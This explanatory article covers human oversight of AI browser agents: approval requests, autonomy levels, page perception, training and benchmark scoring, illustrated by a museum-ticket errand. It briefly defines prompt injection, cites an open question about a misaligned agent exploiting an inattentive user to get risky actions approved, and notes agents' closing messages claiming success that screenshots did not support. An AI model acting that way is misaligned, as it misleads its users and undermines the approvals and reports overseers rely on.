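# Human oversight of AI agents that operate a web browser

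## What is a computer-use agent, and what does overseeing one involve?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a graphical interface with clicks, typing and scrolling, much as a person would. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works in a web browser. It repeatedly observes the current page, chooses an action and carries it out. People use browser agents for tasks such as shopping, making bookings and filling in forms. A browser agent can often press any button its user could, including those that spend money or send messages, so companies and researchers have built ways for a person to steer, check and stop it. Human oversight covers all of these.

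A user might ask a browser agent to buy two tickets to the city museum for Saturday. The museum's website sells timed entry, charges extra for a special exhibition, offers a student rate, and adds a donation at checkout unless the visitor unticks a box. Tickets are not refundable. The request leaves almost all of these choices open, but the agent can still complete the purchase because each has an option that the checkout will accept.

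### Chatbots, scripts and programming interfaces

A chatbot that receives the same request answers with text, such as opening hours, prices, and perhaps a link. The user does the buying, so a wrong answer does no harm until the user acts on it.

A computer-use agent operates a website by choosing each action based on the current page. Older web automation uses scripts, in which a programmer specifies in advance which address to open, which button to click by its label and which fields to fill in. A script is cheap to run and predictable because it does the same thing every time, but it breaks when the site is redesigned. An agent may keep working after a redesign, but nobody can know in advance what it will do, and this unpredictability creates much of the need for oversight.

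Other agents skip the page and call a service's programming interface (API), a set of structured commands that the service offers to other software. An agent that sends the command "two adults, Saturday, 11:00" has no button to misread. But this works only if the museum offers an API, and many sites don't, so current products use both methods. ChatGPT agent, as OpenAI described it in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), could fetch a user's calendar through an API and use a visual browser for sites designed for humans. Meta's agent Muse uses a connector, a ready-made link to a company's service, where one exists and the merchant's website where it doesn't, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agent of that name does the same. When an agent makes a purchase by command, the person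 overseeing it has no web page to look at and must rely on the agent's description of the purchase.

### What the person is there for

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for keeping a person involved. Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft for studying how people and agents work together. One of their reasons is that agents make mistakes. As of July 2025, agents performed worse than people at browsing and most other computer work. In the museum errand, the agent might pick Sunday or submit the order twice.

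A person can also supply preferences that the request leaves out. Even a flawless agent couldn't tell from the request whether the special exhibition is worth the extra money to the user. Oversight can also prevent harm beyond a failed task, such as an irreversible payment or the exposure of private data. Some of that harm comes from attackers. In a prompt injection, someone places text in content the agent reads, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. Finally, a person may want to keep some decisions even when the agent would decide well. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point to tasks that have intrinsic value for the person doing them, such as practising a language.

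Of these purposes, error correction becomes less valuable as agents become more reliable. Mozannar and colleagues expect human involvement to remain essential for resolving unforeseen ambiguities and preserving human agency. That seems right for agency but is only partly right for preferences, because newer products store what users tell them. In *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta says that Muse can act on details a user mentioned only once. A user who always visits museums in the morning may not need to say so again, but will still need to say whether a particular exhibition appeals to them.

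Involving the user can also make results worse. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge many studies in which people and AI together did worse than one of them alone, because people relied on the AI too much or too little. Feng and colleagues add that users may introduce errors the agent would have avoided when the material is too complex for them to follow. That risk is lower with museum tickets, because the user understands the task completely and knows better than anyone what would count as success.

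### Five points at which a person can step in

The user can first exercise oversight before giving the agent any errand, by setting **standing permissions** that specify which accounts the agent may use and what it may do there without asking. Users of OpenAI's Dots choose which apps an agent can reach and set rules for when it acts alone and when it must ask, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. Companies add limits that the user cannot lift. Claude Duet will not trade securities or move money between financial accounts even if the user approves, Mynavi News reported. For the tickets, a user might allow spending up to a fixed sum, only on the museum's site. Such a rule needs no further attention once set, but the user writes it without seeing the particular case, so a spending cap would not stop the agent from buying tickets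 for the wrong date.

Before acting on a request, the agent can lay out a **plan**. In co-planning, the person and the agent agree on this plan first. In Magentic-UI, the plan is a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list directly or ask for changes by message, and the agent doesn't carry out any steps until the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent may reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change that step. For the museum, the user might replace a ticket reseller with the official site. A plan can't settle anything the agent has yet to find out, such as whether Saturday morning is sold out.

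**During the task**, the person can watch and take over. In watch mode, the person follows the agent's actions live and can stop it. A handoff passes control of the browser from agent to person, or back. Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser next to a written account of its progress, and the user takes control as soon as they act in that browser. ChatGPT agent had a similar takeover mode, which people used for tasks such as logging in, and OpenAI said it did not collect or store what they typed there. A user who sees the agent click on Sunday can correct it before the agent pays, but someone who watches the whole purchase spends about as long on the tickets as the agent does.

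A less demanding arrangement involves the person only when the agent reaches a **risky action**. The agent pauses, shows what it proposes to do, and waits for a yes or no. This pause is called an approval request, and the mechanism that decides which actions trigger one is called an action guard. Mynavi News reported that Claude Duet needs the user's go-ahead for payments, deletions, signatures on documents and outgoing messages. Meta says Muse seeks approval for actions such as emails and purchases. In the museum errand, the agent would naturally pause before clicking "Pay". The value of the user's approval then depends heavily on what the request shows. If it lists two tickets and a total but leaves out the donation, the user approves the donation without knowing it.

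**At the end**, the person can check the result against the request. The agent's trace, which is the record of its plan, actions, explanations and screenshots, helps with this. Users of Magentic-UI can go through the actions behind each step or ask follow-up questions. Here the check is easy because the confirmation shows the date, the time and the number of tickets. But it comes too late to undo much, since the tickets are not refundable. Final checks are more useful when the agent produces information or a draft that the user has yet to act on.

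A person can oversee a single errand at several of these points. Mozannar and colleagues describe an employee who uses Magentic-UI to book a shuttle to work. The employee corrects the booking link and pick-up spot in the plan, then interrupts the agent to choose a different seat. She or he enters the payment details and approves the booking, and afterwards traces the agent's actions to make sure it booked the right shuttle.

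### The roles a user can take

Feng and colleagues sort these arrangements by the role that falls to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they separate it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent with nothing but a calculator has little agency, yet it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with a browser, a terminal and a user's passwords has a great deal of agency, and its autonomy is low if it must consult the user before every action. Autonomy is therefore something that developers choose, and they can choose a low level for a very capable agent. Applied to the museum, the five levels look like this:

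| Level | User's role | Buying the tickets | Control the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user goes through the museum's site; the agent summarises ticket types when asked | Full control of the workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and looks for free slots; the user edits the plan and picks the exhibition | Can edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks what time suits and whether the exhibition is of interest | Can answer, pause the agent and request changes; perhaps no direct takeover |
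| 4 | Approver | The agent settles on 11:00 and standard tickets, then stops for a login or the payment | Can approve or refuse, supply credentials, and name in advance the actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent buys the tickets; the user can read the log | An emergency off-switch |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is larger than it looks, because the user goes from being consulted to approving a choice the agent has already made. When scheduling a meeting, for example, an agent might ask a consultant "What time suits you?" but ask an approver to confirm 11:00. Both users have a say, but the approver's easiest response is to say yes. Feng and colleagues list the risk of meaningless rubber-stamping among the open questions for level 4. They also ask how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and how to stop a misaligned agent from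 exploiting an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

Feng and colleagues class Operator, OpenAI's first browser agent, at level 2. They wrote before Muse, Dots and Duet existed. Judging by the companies' descriptions, those products are closest to level 4, because the user hands over a goal and the agent comes back when it needs approval. But the levels describe moments in a task better than whole products, since the user can take on several roles during one errand. For example, someone who messages Muse halfway through to ask for a later slot is acting as a consultant.

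Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success threshold, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. This fits awkwardly with their own definition because the test measures capability as well as design. An agent that developers designed to run alone, but built badly, would fail the first round and be assigned a lower level.

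Sheridan and Verplank drew up an early scale of this kind, with ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the lineage from that scale before adopting the five levels of Feng and colleagues. The same role name can refer to the user on one scale and the AI on another, which can confuse readers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five user roles with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" and "collaborator" are roles of the AI. On that scale, an AI consultant acts only when a human invokes it, which is close to the level at which Feng and colleagues call the user an operator.

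### Products from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic released "computer use", a feature that let developers have its Claude model control a mouse and keyboard to browse the internet, schedule appointments and fill in forms. NZ Herald's *Anthropic says latest AI model can control users’ computers* reported that Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, spoke of "automating the drudgery of life". OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. In July 2025 it folded Operator's functions into ChatGPT agent and announced that Operator's site would close in a few weeks. OpenAI has since marked the ChatGPT agent launch announcement as outdated and refers readers elsewhere for current agentic work.

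Also in 2025, companies put agents in users' own browsers. The search company Perplexity launched its browser Comet in July. In August, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, a side-panel extension, with 1,000 Max plan subscribers. The extension had no access to financial sites by default and needed the user's approval before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, according to Mezha's *Anthropic запускає браузерного ШІ-агента Claude для Chrome*. OpenAI released the browser ChatGPT Atlas for macOS in October.

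OpenAI discontinued Atlas, setting 9 August 2026 as its last day, and moved its features into the ChatGPT app and a browser extension. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reports that James Sun of OpenAI explained it was harder to persuade people to change browsers than to add features to the ones they already used. BGR still listed Comet among the alternatives in July 2026. Anthropic's extension, now called Claude in Chrome, was on the company's product menu in October 2026, when it published *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026).

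The personal agents of 2026 work in the background, each on its own cloud computer, while the user is away. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September and brought it to the United Kingdom in November. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September and began rolling it out gradually to Pro and Business Premium subscribers. When a Dot has no assigned task, it may do research in connected apps but cannot send messages or control the browser, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. Anthropic announced Duet on 21 October as a research preview with a waitlist, at first for US subscribers only. People Matters' *Anthropic brings Claude Duet AI agent app to India* reports that Duet was still a preview in late November, when Anthropic extended it to India and opened a public beta for Team plans.

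Duet would be an odd choice for the museum errand because Anthropic has acknowledged that it is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* noted that users could not view its browser at launch. The user therefore could not have watched it pick the wrong day and would have had to catch the mistake in the approval request.

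## How does an agent read a web page and act on it?

A browser agent carries out a task, such as buying museum tickets, by repeating a short loop, whether or not the user can watch. The browser supplies an observation of the current page, such as a screenshot. A model chooses an action, the browser performs it, and the updated page becomes the next observation. Each round is called a step. The agent stops when the model chooses an action that ends the task, or when it reaches the step limit its developers set.

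Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MintAct*, a report on a family of small agent models from Apple, write the choice of action as a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid g, h_t, o_t)$$

Here $g$ is the goal in the user's words and $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. The history $h_t$ holds the earlier observations and actions, along with the reasoning the model wrote before each action. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model with parameters $\theta$. It gives each possible action a probability, and the sign $\sim$ means that the agent draws one action from that distribution, so the same request on the same page can lead to different clicks. Everything the agent knows about this particular errand must come from $g$, $h_t$ and $o_t$, so if the user is a student and has never said so, even a skilled agent can't reliably get the student rate.

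### Six steps towards two tickets

Suppose the museum's home page is already open. The purchase might then go like this:

| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page with a "Book tickets" button | Click "Book tickets" |
| 2 | Calendar with no date selected | Click Saturday |
| 3 | List of entry times, with 11:00 still free | Click 11:00 |
| 4 | Standard and student tickets, each with an empty quantity box | Type "2" beside "Standard" |
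| 5 | Checkout page with a donation box already ticked | Untick the donation |
| 6 | Total for two tickets and a "Pay" button | Ask the user whether to pay |

If the user says yes, the agent presses "Pay", observes the confirmation and ends the task.

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the 17 actions available to Microsoft's Fara1.5, a family of small browser models. Most are clicks, key presses, scrolling and navigation. Others let a model ask the user a question, store a fact for later or end the task.

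Storing facts matters because the agent's history is incomplete in practice. Screenshots take up a lot of the model's input, so Fara1.5 keeps only the three most recent, along with all its earlier thoughts and actions. By step 6, it no longer has the screenshot of the calendar from step 2. If the agent wrote "I'll click Saturday" but clicked Sunday, its notes now wrongly indicate that it chose Saturday, and it can catch the mistake only if the checkout page shows the date.

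### What the model receives

The donation box at step 5 might sit below the visible part of the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise web agents, notes that an agent working from images may have to scroll before it can select an element there, while an agent that receives the page's structure may already have the element in its input. If the box is out of view, an image-based agent that never scrolls would buy the donation with no sign of it in the images it receives.

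The benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) uses screenshots as its main input because every program can supply one, whereas many applications don't expose clean data about their buttons and menus. Fara1.5 adds only the first 100 characters of the page's address to the screenshot, which helps it distinguish product pages that look alike.

The main alternative to an image is text. A browser turns a page's code into a tree of elements called the document object model, or DOM. The DOM covers the whole page, including parts that are off screen, but *Building Browser Agents* (2025) warns that the raw DOM of a realistic web application quickly becomes impractical to pass to a model. Browsers also build a leaner version, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive software. It records what each element is (a link, a button, a heading), its label and its state. Agent software typically writes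 each element on one line with an identifier, as *Region4Web* (2026) describes. The museum's button might become `[41] button "Pay"`.

The quality of the accessibility tree depends on the site's labels. Many sites don't fully meet accessibility guidelines, and an unlabelled shopping-basket icon may appear to the model as a button without a name.

Developers can also draw a numbered mark over each element in the screenshot that the agent can use, and let the model choose an element by its number. In *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark for Salesforce's business software, the model also receives a list of what the marks refer to, where number 4, for example, is the "Favorites list" button. The marks clutter the screenshot, and elements that the software fails to detect get no number. Many designs therefore combine inputs. The web agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Shanghai company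 Qiji Zhifeng, receives both a screenshot and DOM information.

### Grounding, and how it fails

After the model chooses to press "Pay", it still has to find the button. Matching an intended action to the right element or screen position is called grounding. Gao and colleagues treat it as a one-step version of the loop, in which the model takes a screenshot and an instruction and outputs a pair of coordinates.

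*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's input affects its success on 2,910 small web tasks, which took a person 2.7 actions on average. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent must set two filters in the invoice table and press that table's "Apply" button. The researchers ran the same models in the same software and changed only what the model received and how it specified where to act. A model given the accessibility tree or numbered marks named an element, while a model given only the screenshot gave coordinates. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed.

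| Model | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Numbered marks | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini scored 34 percentage points lower when it had to work from screenshots instead of the page's structure, while GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher. Structure seems to help most when a model is weak at reading images, but stronger models can also need it on busy pages. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 completed 86.1% of tasks from screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. On pages with a medium amount of clutter, it completed 72.6% from screenshots and 82.3% with the tree. For example, on a museum page with banners and two calendars side by side, a click aimed by coordinates can land on the wrong calendar.

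Agents that act on elements have trouble with other actions, such as dragging. Guan and colleagues also tested Browser-Use, an open-source framework that gives the model DOM information and lets it take up to four actions per turn. It had the highest overall scores but completed only 29.7% of tasks in the family that includes drag-and-drop, compared with 57.4% for agents using only screenshots. Its element commands could not reproduce a real drag. Sliders were hard for agents with every type of input. The agents usually found the right slider but then overshot or undershot the value until they ran out of steps.

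Grounding therefore explains only some of the failures. Across 8,864 failed runs, Guan and colleagues attributed 11.2% mainly to choosing the wrong target and 20.2% to misjudging sliders and similar controls. In another 11.6%, the agent never pressed the button to save its choices. A person could easily miss this error because the page may already display the right values.

These results probably overstate how well the accessibility tree works, because the test pages use well-known component libraries, whose labels are likely to be better than those on many live sites. The results may also understate how well screenshots work, since the researchers didn't use the AI companies' own computer-use software and the screenshots showed no mouse pointer.

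The choice between coordinates and elements also affects how easily a person can oversee the agent. Coordinates work on anything visible, including a seating plan drawn as one picture. But if a banner loads after the screenshot and pushes the page down, the click lands on whatever has moved into that spot. A stable element identifier still works after such a shift, provided the element is in the list. It also leaves a clearer record, because a person or a simple filter can understand "Click button 'Pay'" on its own. To interpret "click (482, 314)", they would need the screenshot or the model's own account of what it was doing.

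### One model or a team of agents

Fara1.5 uses one model for the whole loop. The model takes in screenshots and outputs a short written thought and a single action. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research prototype by Mozannar and colleagues, instead divides the work. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, communicates with the user, writes the plan and hands out tasks. Each plan step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that should carry it out. In a plan for the museum, the web agent might search for free times, the user might choose the exhibition, and the web agent might then handle the checkout.

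Once the user has accepted the plan, the Orchestrator works through it in rounds:

1. It fills in a progress ledger, which records whether the plan needs changing, whether the current plan step is complete, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should receive.
2. If the plan needs changing, it drafts a new one and goes back to the user for approval.
3. Otherwise, if the plan step is complete, it moves on to the next one. After the last, it writes the final answer.
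4. If work remains, it sends the instruction to the agent named in the ledger, and a new round begins.

The web agent, WebSurfer, runs its own observe-and-act loop inside such a round. It can take several steps before it reports back with a list of its actions and a screenshot of the final page. A code agent writes and runs programs, and retries up to three times if one fails. A file agent finds and converts documents. Developers can add more agents that have their own tools.

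The user is also a member of this team. The Orchestrator assigns jobs using a short description of each member. According to the user's description, they share the web agent's browser, cannot write code, and can help with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The description also includes an instruction to try the other agents before asking the user for help. These few sentences of plain English largely determine how often the system contacts the user, apart from approval requests, which a separate action guard triggers.

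Awadallah and colleagues used a team of agents based on Magentic-UI to produce training data for the earlier model Fara-7B. For Fara1.5, they replaced the team with a single agent built on GPT-5.4, and success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular websites, rose from 67% to 83%. This is weak evidence against teams because the new system also used a stronger model, but it suggests that a strong model may not need the work divided among several agents.

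The case for using a team of models is stronger when the models are small. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* presents the successor to Magentic-UI, in which a 14-billion-parameter model plans, writes code and hands browser work to another model, Fara1.5, so that each has a narrower job. The system also limits the input each model receives at every step, because small models perform worse as their input grows.

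### How models learn to operate websites

Language models learn from the vast amount of text on the internet. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) points out that no comparable collection shows how people use computers. Developers therefore have to produce demonstrations, and they now use other AI models for much of this work.

For Fara1.5, the GPT-5.4 agent attempted a large number of tasks while another language model played the user. Three automated checks then filtered the attempts by whether the result was right, whether the agent had wasted actions, and whether it had consulted the user when it should have. The smaller model learned from the remaining attempts one step at a time, by predicting the next thought and action from the history. About 9% of the training examples covered only grounding, such as clicking the plus icon when instructed to increase a quantity by one.

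As part of this training, Microsoft taught Fara-7B to always stop at points such as a final payment, and taught Fara1.5 to ask the user at such points and finish the task if they agree. This behavior is only a learned tendency, so a model can still fail to stop on an unfamiliar page.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* points out that an agent working alone gets into situations that the demonstrations never covered. For example, if the demonstrator never opens the wrong calendar, the demonstrations can't show how to leave it. Reinforcement learning addresses this by letting the model practise. NorthCUA's developers have the model attempt the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, so Gao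 and colleagues tried each desktop task eight times and favoured those with a success rate near 50%.

Training an agent on the museum's real site would create thousands of unwanted bookings, so developers build practice sites where mistakes do no harm. Gao and colleagues trained their model partly on recordings of real websites, replayed offline, and partly on websites that a coding agent wrote from scratch. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a coding agent that rebuilds existing sites from screenshots, with scripts to reset them after each attempt. For Fara1.5, Microsoft made six replicas of services such as email, calendars and marketplaces. Microsoft controlled the replicas' databases, so it could check whether a message had been sent without relying on a screenshot. *DynaWeb* (2026) replaces the working site with a second model that predicts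 the page that would follow each action.

An imitation website can leave out the awkward parts of the original, such as a slow payment page or a pre-ticked donation. It is also unclear how much of an agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning. Fara1.5 learned only from demonstrations, and its 9-billion-parameter version completed 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. Gao and colleagues trained Apple's 8-billion-parameter model with both demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and reported 39.1%. The comparison is loose because each group ran its own tests and Apple's model also had to learn to use phones and desktop programs, but it suggests that good demonstrations can make a small model quite capable.

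### Where the browser runs

An agent can work in the user's own browser, as Claude in Chrome does. It can then use every account the user is logged in to, which makes the museum purchase easy but also gives the agent access to the user's email and bank. The user sees the pages on their own screen and can close the tab. CowPilot, a research system that Mozannar and colleagues compare with their own, is also a browser extension and lets the user pause and resume the agent.

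Magentic-UI instead starts a separate browser on the user's machine inside a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. This browser has no access to the user's files, history or existing logins. The user can log in to only the museum's site there, which keeps every other account out of the agent's reach. The user still has to watch and take over when needed, because the sandbox does not prevent the agent from making a purchase for the wrong day once the user has logged in.

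The third possibility is a computer in the cloud, where Muse, Dots and Duet run, so closing the user's laptop doesn't stop the agent. What the user can see and interrupt depends on what the company has built. ChatGPT agent let users take over its browser, while Duet at first didn't show them a browser.

### When commands can replace clicks

If a service has a programming interface (API), an agent can use that instead of the web page. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for describing an API's commands to a model as tools, each with a name and a list of the inputs it needs.

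*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 729 tasks in three business systems. One kind used a browser, another used ready-made MCP tools, and the third wrote its own code to call the APIs directly. Depending on the model, the browser agents completed 69% to 80% of the tasks and the code-writing agents 73% to 79%, but the browser agents cost roughly two to eight times as much to run. The MCP agents completed only 33% to 39%. They were usually the cheapest to run, though some of the code-writing agents cost less.

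Missing tools explain much of that gap. When asked to order an iPad, the MCP agent found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. More tools wouldn't necessarily have helped. These agents did worst in the system with 83 narrow tools and best in the one with seven general tools that could create or change any kind of record. The researchers used existing tools without changing them, so their result shows weaknesses in those tool sets rather than in MCP itself.

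Agents often don't use tools even when suitable ones are available. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested agents that could either click or call a tool, and they called a tool in fewer than a quarter of the tasks where one was available. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that adding tools to web agents generally increased the amount of text the model had to process.

None of this helps an agent get the tickets if the museum has no API. WebMCP is meant to fill that gap by letting a web page offer tools to an agent. Freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026), a guide for developers, gives the example of a shop where one tool searches for a keyboard under a certain price and another puts it in the basket. A museum could offer a tool that takes a date, a time and a number of tickets, so the agent wouldn't have to find Saturday on a calendar.

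WebMCP also needs the page to be open. *Intent to Experiment*, the proposal to test it in Chrome, explains that the agent works through the site's own interface, which it shares with the user. A shopper can therefore watch the agent add items to the basket, which they couldn't do if it bought them through an API.

WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced a public trial in June, starting with version 149 of the browser. The draft specification comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and is not on track to become an official standard. The team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, opposes it. In a response quoted in Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team argues that sites should improve the labels in their pages, which would help both agents and people who use screen readers. It also objects that an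 agent has to choose a tool by its description, with no guarantee that the description is accurate. A tool described as reserving two tickets could also charge the user's card.

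## How often do these agents succeed, and how do they fail?

The best agents of 2026 complete the large majority of short tasks on websites that work as expected. They finish fewer than half of the tasks that take a person an hour or more, even in the most favourable published results. Most of these figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. The results depend heavily on the marking, because the same run can pass on one benchmark and fail on another.

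### How a benchmark marks a task

A benchmark that included the museum errand could grade the agent by the final state of the site, checking the museum's database for two Saturday tickets. It could ask the agent what the tickets cost and compare its answer with the correct price. Or it could show another AI model screenshots of the run and ask whether the agent completed the errand.

OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks from 2024, scores agents on the computer's final state, whatever steps they took to reach it. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each task starts from a saved copy of a virtual computer, and a script inspects the machine once the agent has stopped. AssistantBench compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. WebArena, an early benchmark built on private copies of websites, uses both kinds of check.

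These methods work less well on live sites, where answers change and researchers can't inspect the database. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, therefore used a model as the judge. It first lists the task's requirements, such as a date or a price limit, then picks out the relevant screenshots, and finally decides whether the agent succeeded. It agreed with human markers about 85% of the time. The judge from an older benchmark, WebVoyager, agreed less often, partly because it also read the agent's closing message, which sometimes included claims that the screenshots didn't support.

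Scripts also mis-score runs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two AI models and two groups of people re-mark 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task, and in seven the task was impossible. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it didn't measure how often benchmarks pass runs that should have failed.

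Such errors can change a score substantially. In a sample of WebArena runs that Xue and colleagues discuss, Claude 3.7's success rate was 55.1% when humans marked the attempts and 30.8% under WebArena's own rules.

### Part marks and second attempts

Benchmarks with long tasks often break each one into checkpoints and give it a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out the two usual ways of combining these over $N$ tasks:

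$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Full} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

The partial score is the average share of each task that the agent completed, while the full score counts only the tasks in which it got everything right. Suppose the museum errand had four equal checkpoints (the day, the number of tickets, the ticket type and no donation). An agent that bought two standard tickets without the donation, but for Sunday instead of the right day, would get a partial score of 75% and a full score of zero for that task, and the user would have paid for tickets they can't use.

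The gap between an agent's partial score and its full-completion rate grows with the number of checkpoints. Suppose an agent passes each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently of the others. On tasks with 27 checkpoints, its partial score would be 95%, but it would fully complete 25% of the tasks.

Success rates also depend on how attempts are counted. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 94% of the time, and all three will succeed about 22% of the time. A developer who can check the results and keep the best one may care about the 94%, while someone buying non-refundable tickets cares about the 60% chance that the first attempt succeeds.

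### From WebArena to live websites

WebArena and OSWorld let researchers test agents on working software without touching anyone's real accounts. By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, which uses live websites instead. Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were that good. They wrote a trivial agent that searched Google and opened one of the results, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks.

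Their replacement was Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 live sites. The Google agent solved 22% of a sample of its tasks. People then graded six proper agents on the full set. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four completed between 28% and 31%. Some of the low scores may slightly understate what the agents can do, since the researchers stopped three of the agents after 25 steps to limit costs.

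Agents have improved since then, but it is hard to measure by how much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 22 more evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, all of general models in two open-source frameworks. The best, GPT-5, scored 42.3%, well below Operator's earlier score. The framework also affected the cost. The same Claude model scored 40.0% for $1,577 in one and 36.7% for $246 in the other. Microsoft's GPT-5.4 agent later scored 83%, but in the company's own tests.

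Agents also have little room left to improve on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the original OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's copy of the official table from August, lists a top score of 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run. The aggregator gentic.news puts human experts at 72.4%. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, so these scores don't show that agents now use computers better than people do.

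### Tasks that take an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder successor to OSWorld from the same group. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must read the company's rules, match receipts in an email account against bank charges, find an employee's details in an old report, and ask the user about a discrepancy. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim.

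In June 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and cost about $72 per task. Its partial score was 54.8%. GPT-5.5 cost about a third as much and had a partial score of 49.5%, but fully completed only 13.0% of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues also ran several models at different levels of effort, and found that spending more raised partial scores somewhat but led to relatively few additional completed tasks.

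In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so it is more comparable to June's partial score of 54.8% than to June's success rate, which was less than a third as high as OpenAI's figure. Even the two partial scores come from different tests, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, which *RSIAgent* counts as 82 of the 108. OpenAI also reported the best result at any level of effort.

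| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Tasks | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | All 108, June release | Benchmark's makers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | All 108, June release | Benchmark's makers |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2% | 82 offline tasks, August release | Benchmark's makers, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | 82 offline tasks, August release | OpenAI |
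| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |

The last row comes from a list kept by the vendor Steel.dev. The list also includes an agent from the company Simular, with a partial score of 73.0%, close to Astra's 72.6%, and a full-completion score of 28.25%. Astra's full-completion score could be higher or lower than Simular's, but the comparison shows that a partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finishes. Full-completion scores have probably risen a good deal since June, but the size of the increase is uncertain because Simular and Anthropic both reported their own results, Simular helped write the benchmark, and Anthropic changed the tasks and the marking.

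### What happens when a website misbehaves

Real websites time out, ignore clicks and display misleading messages, while benchmark websites usually work as they should. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such faults affect agents. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven privately hosted sites, covering activities such as email, shopping and travel booking. The agent attempts each task twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers have changed something. The instruction and the definition of success stay the same, so any difference in results should come from the change.

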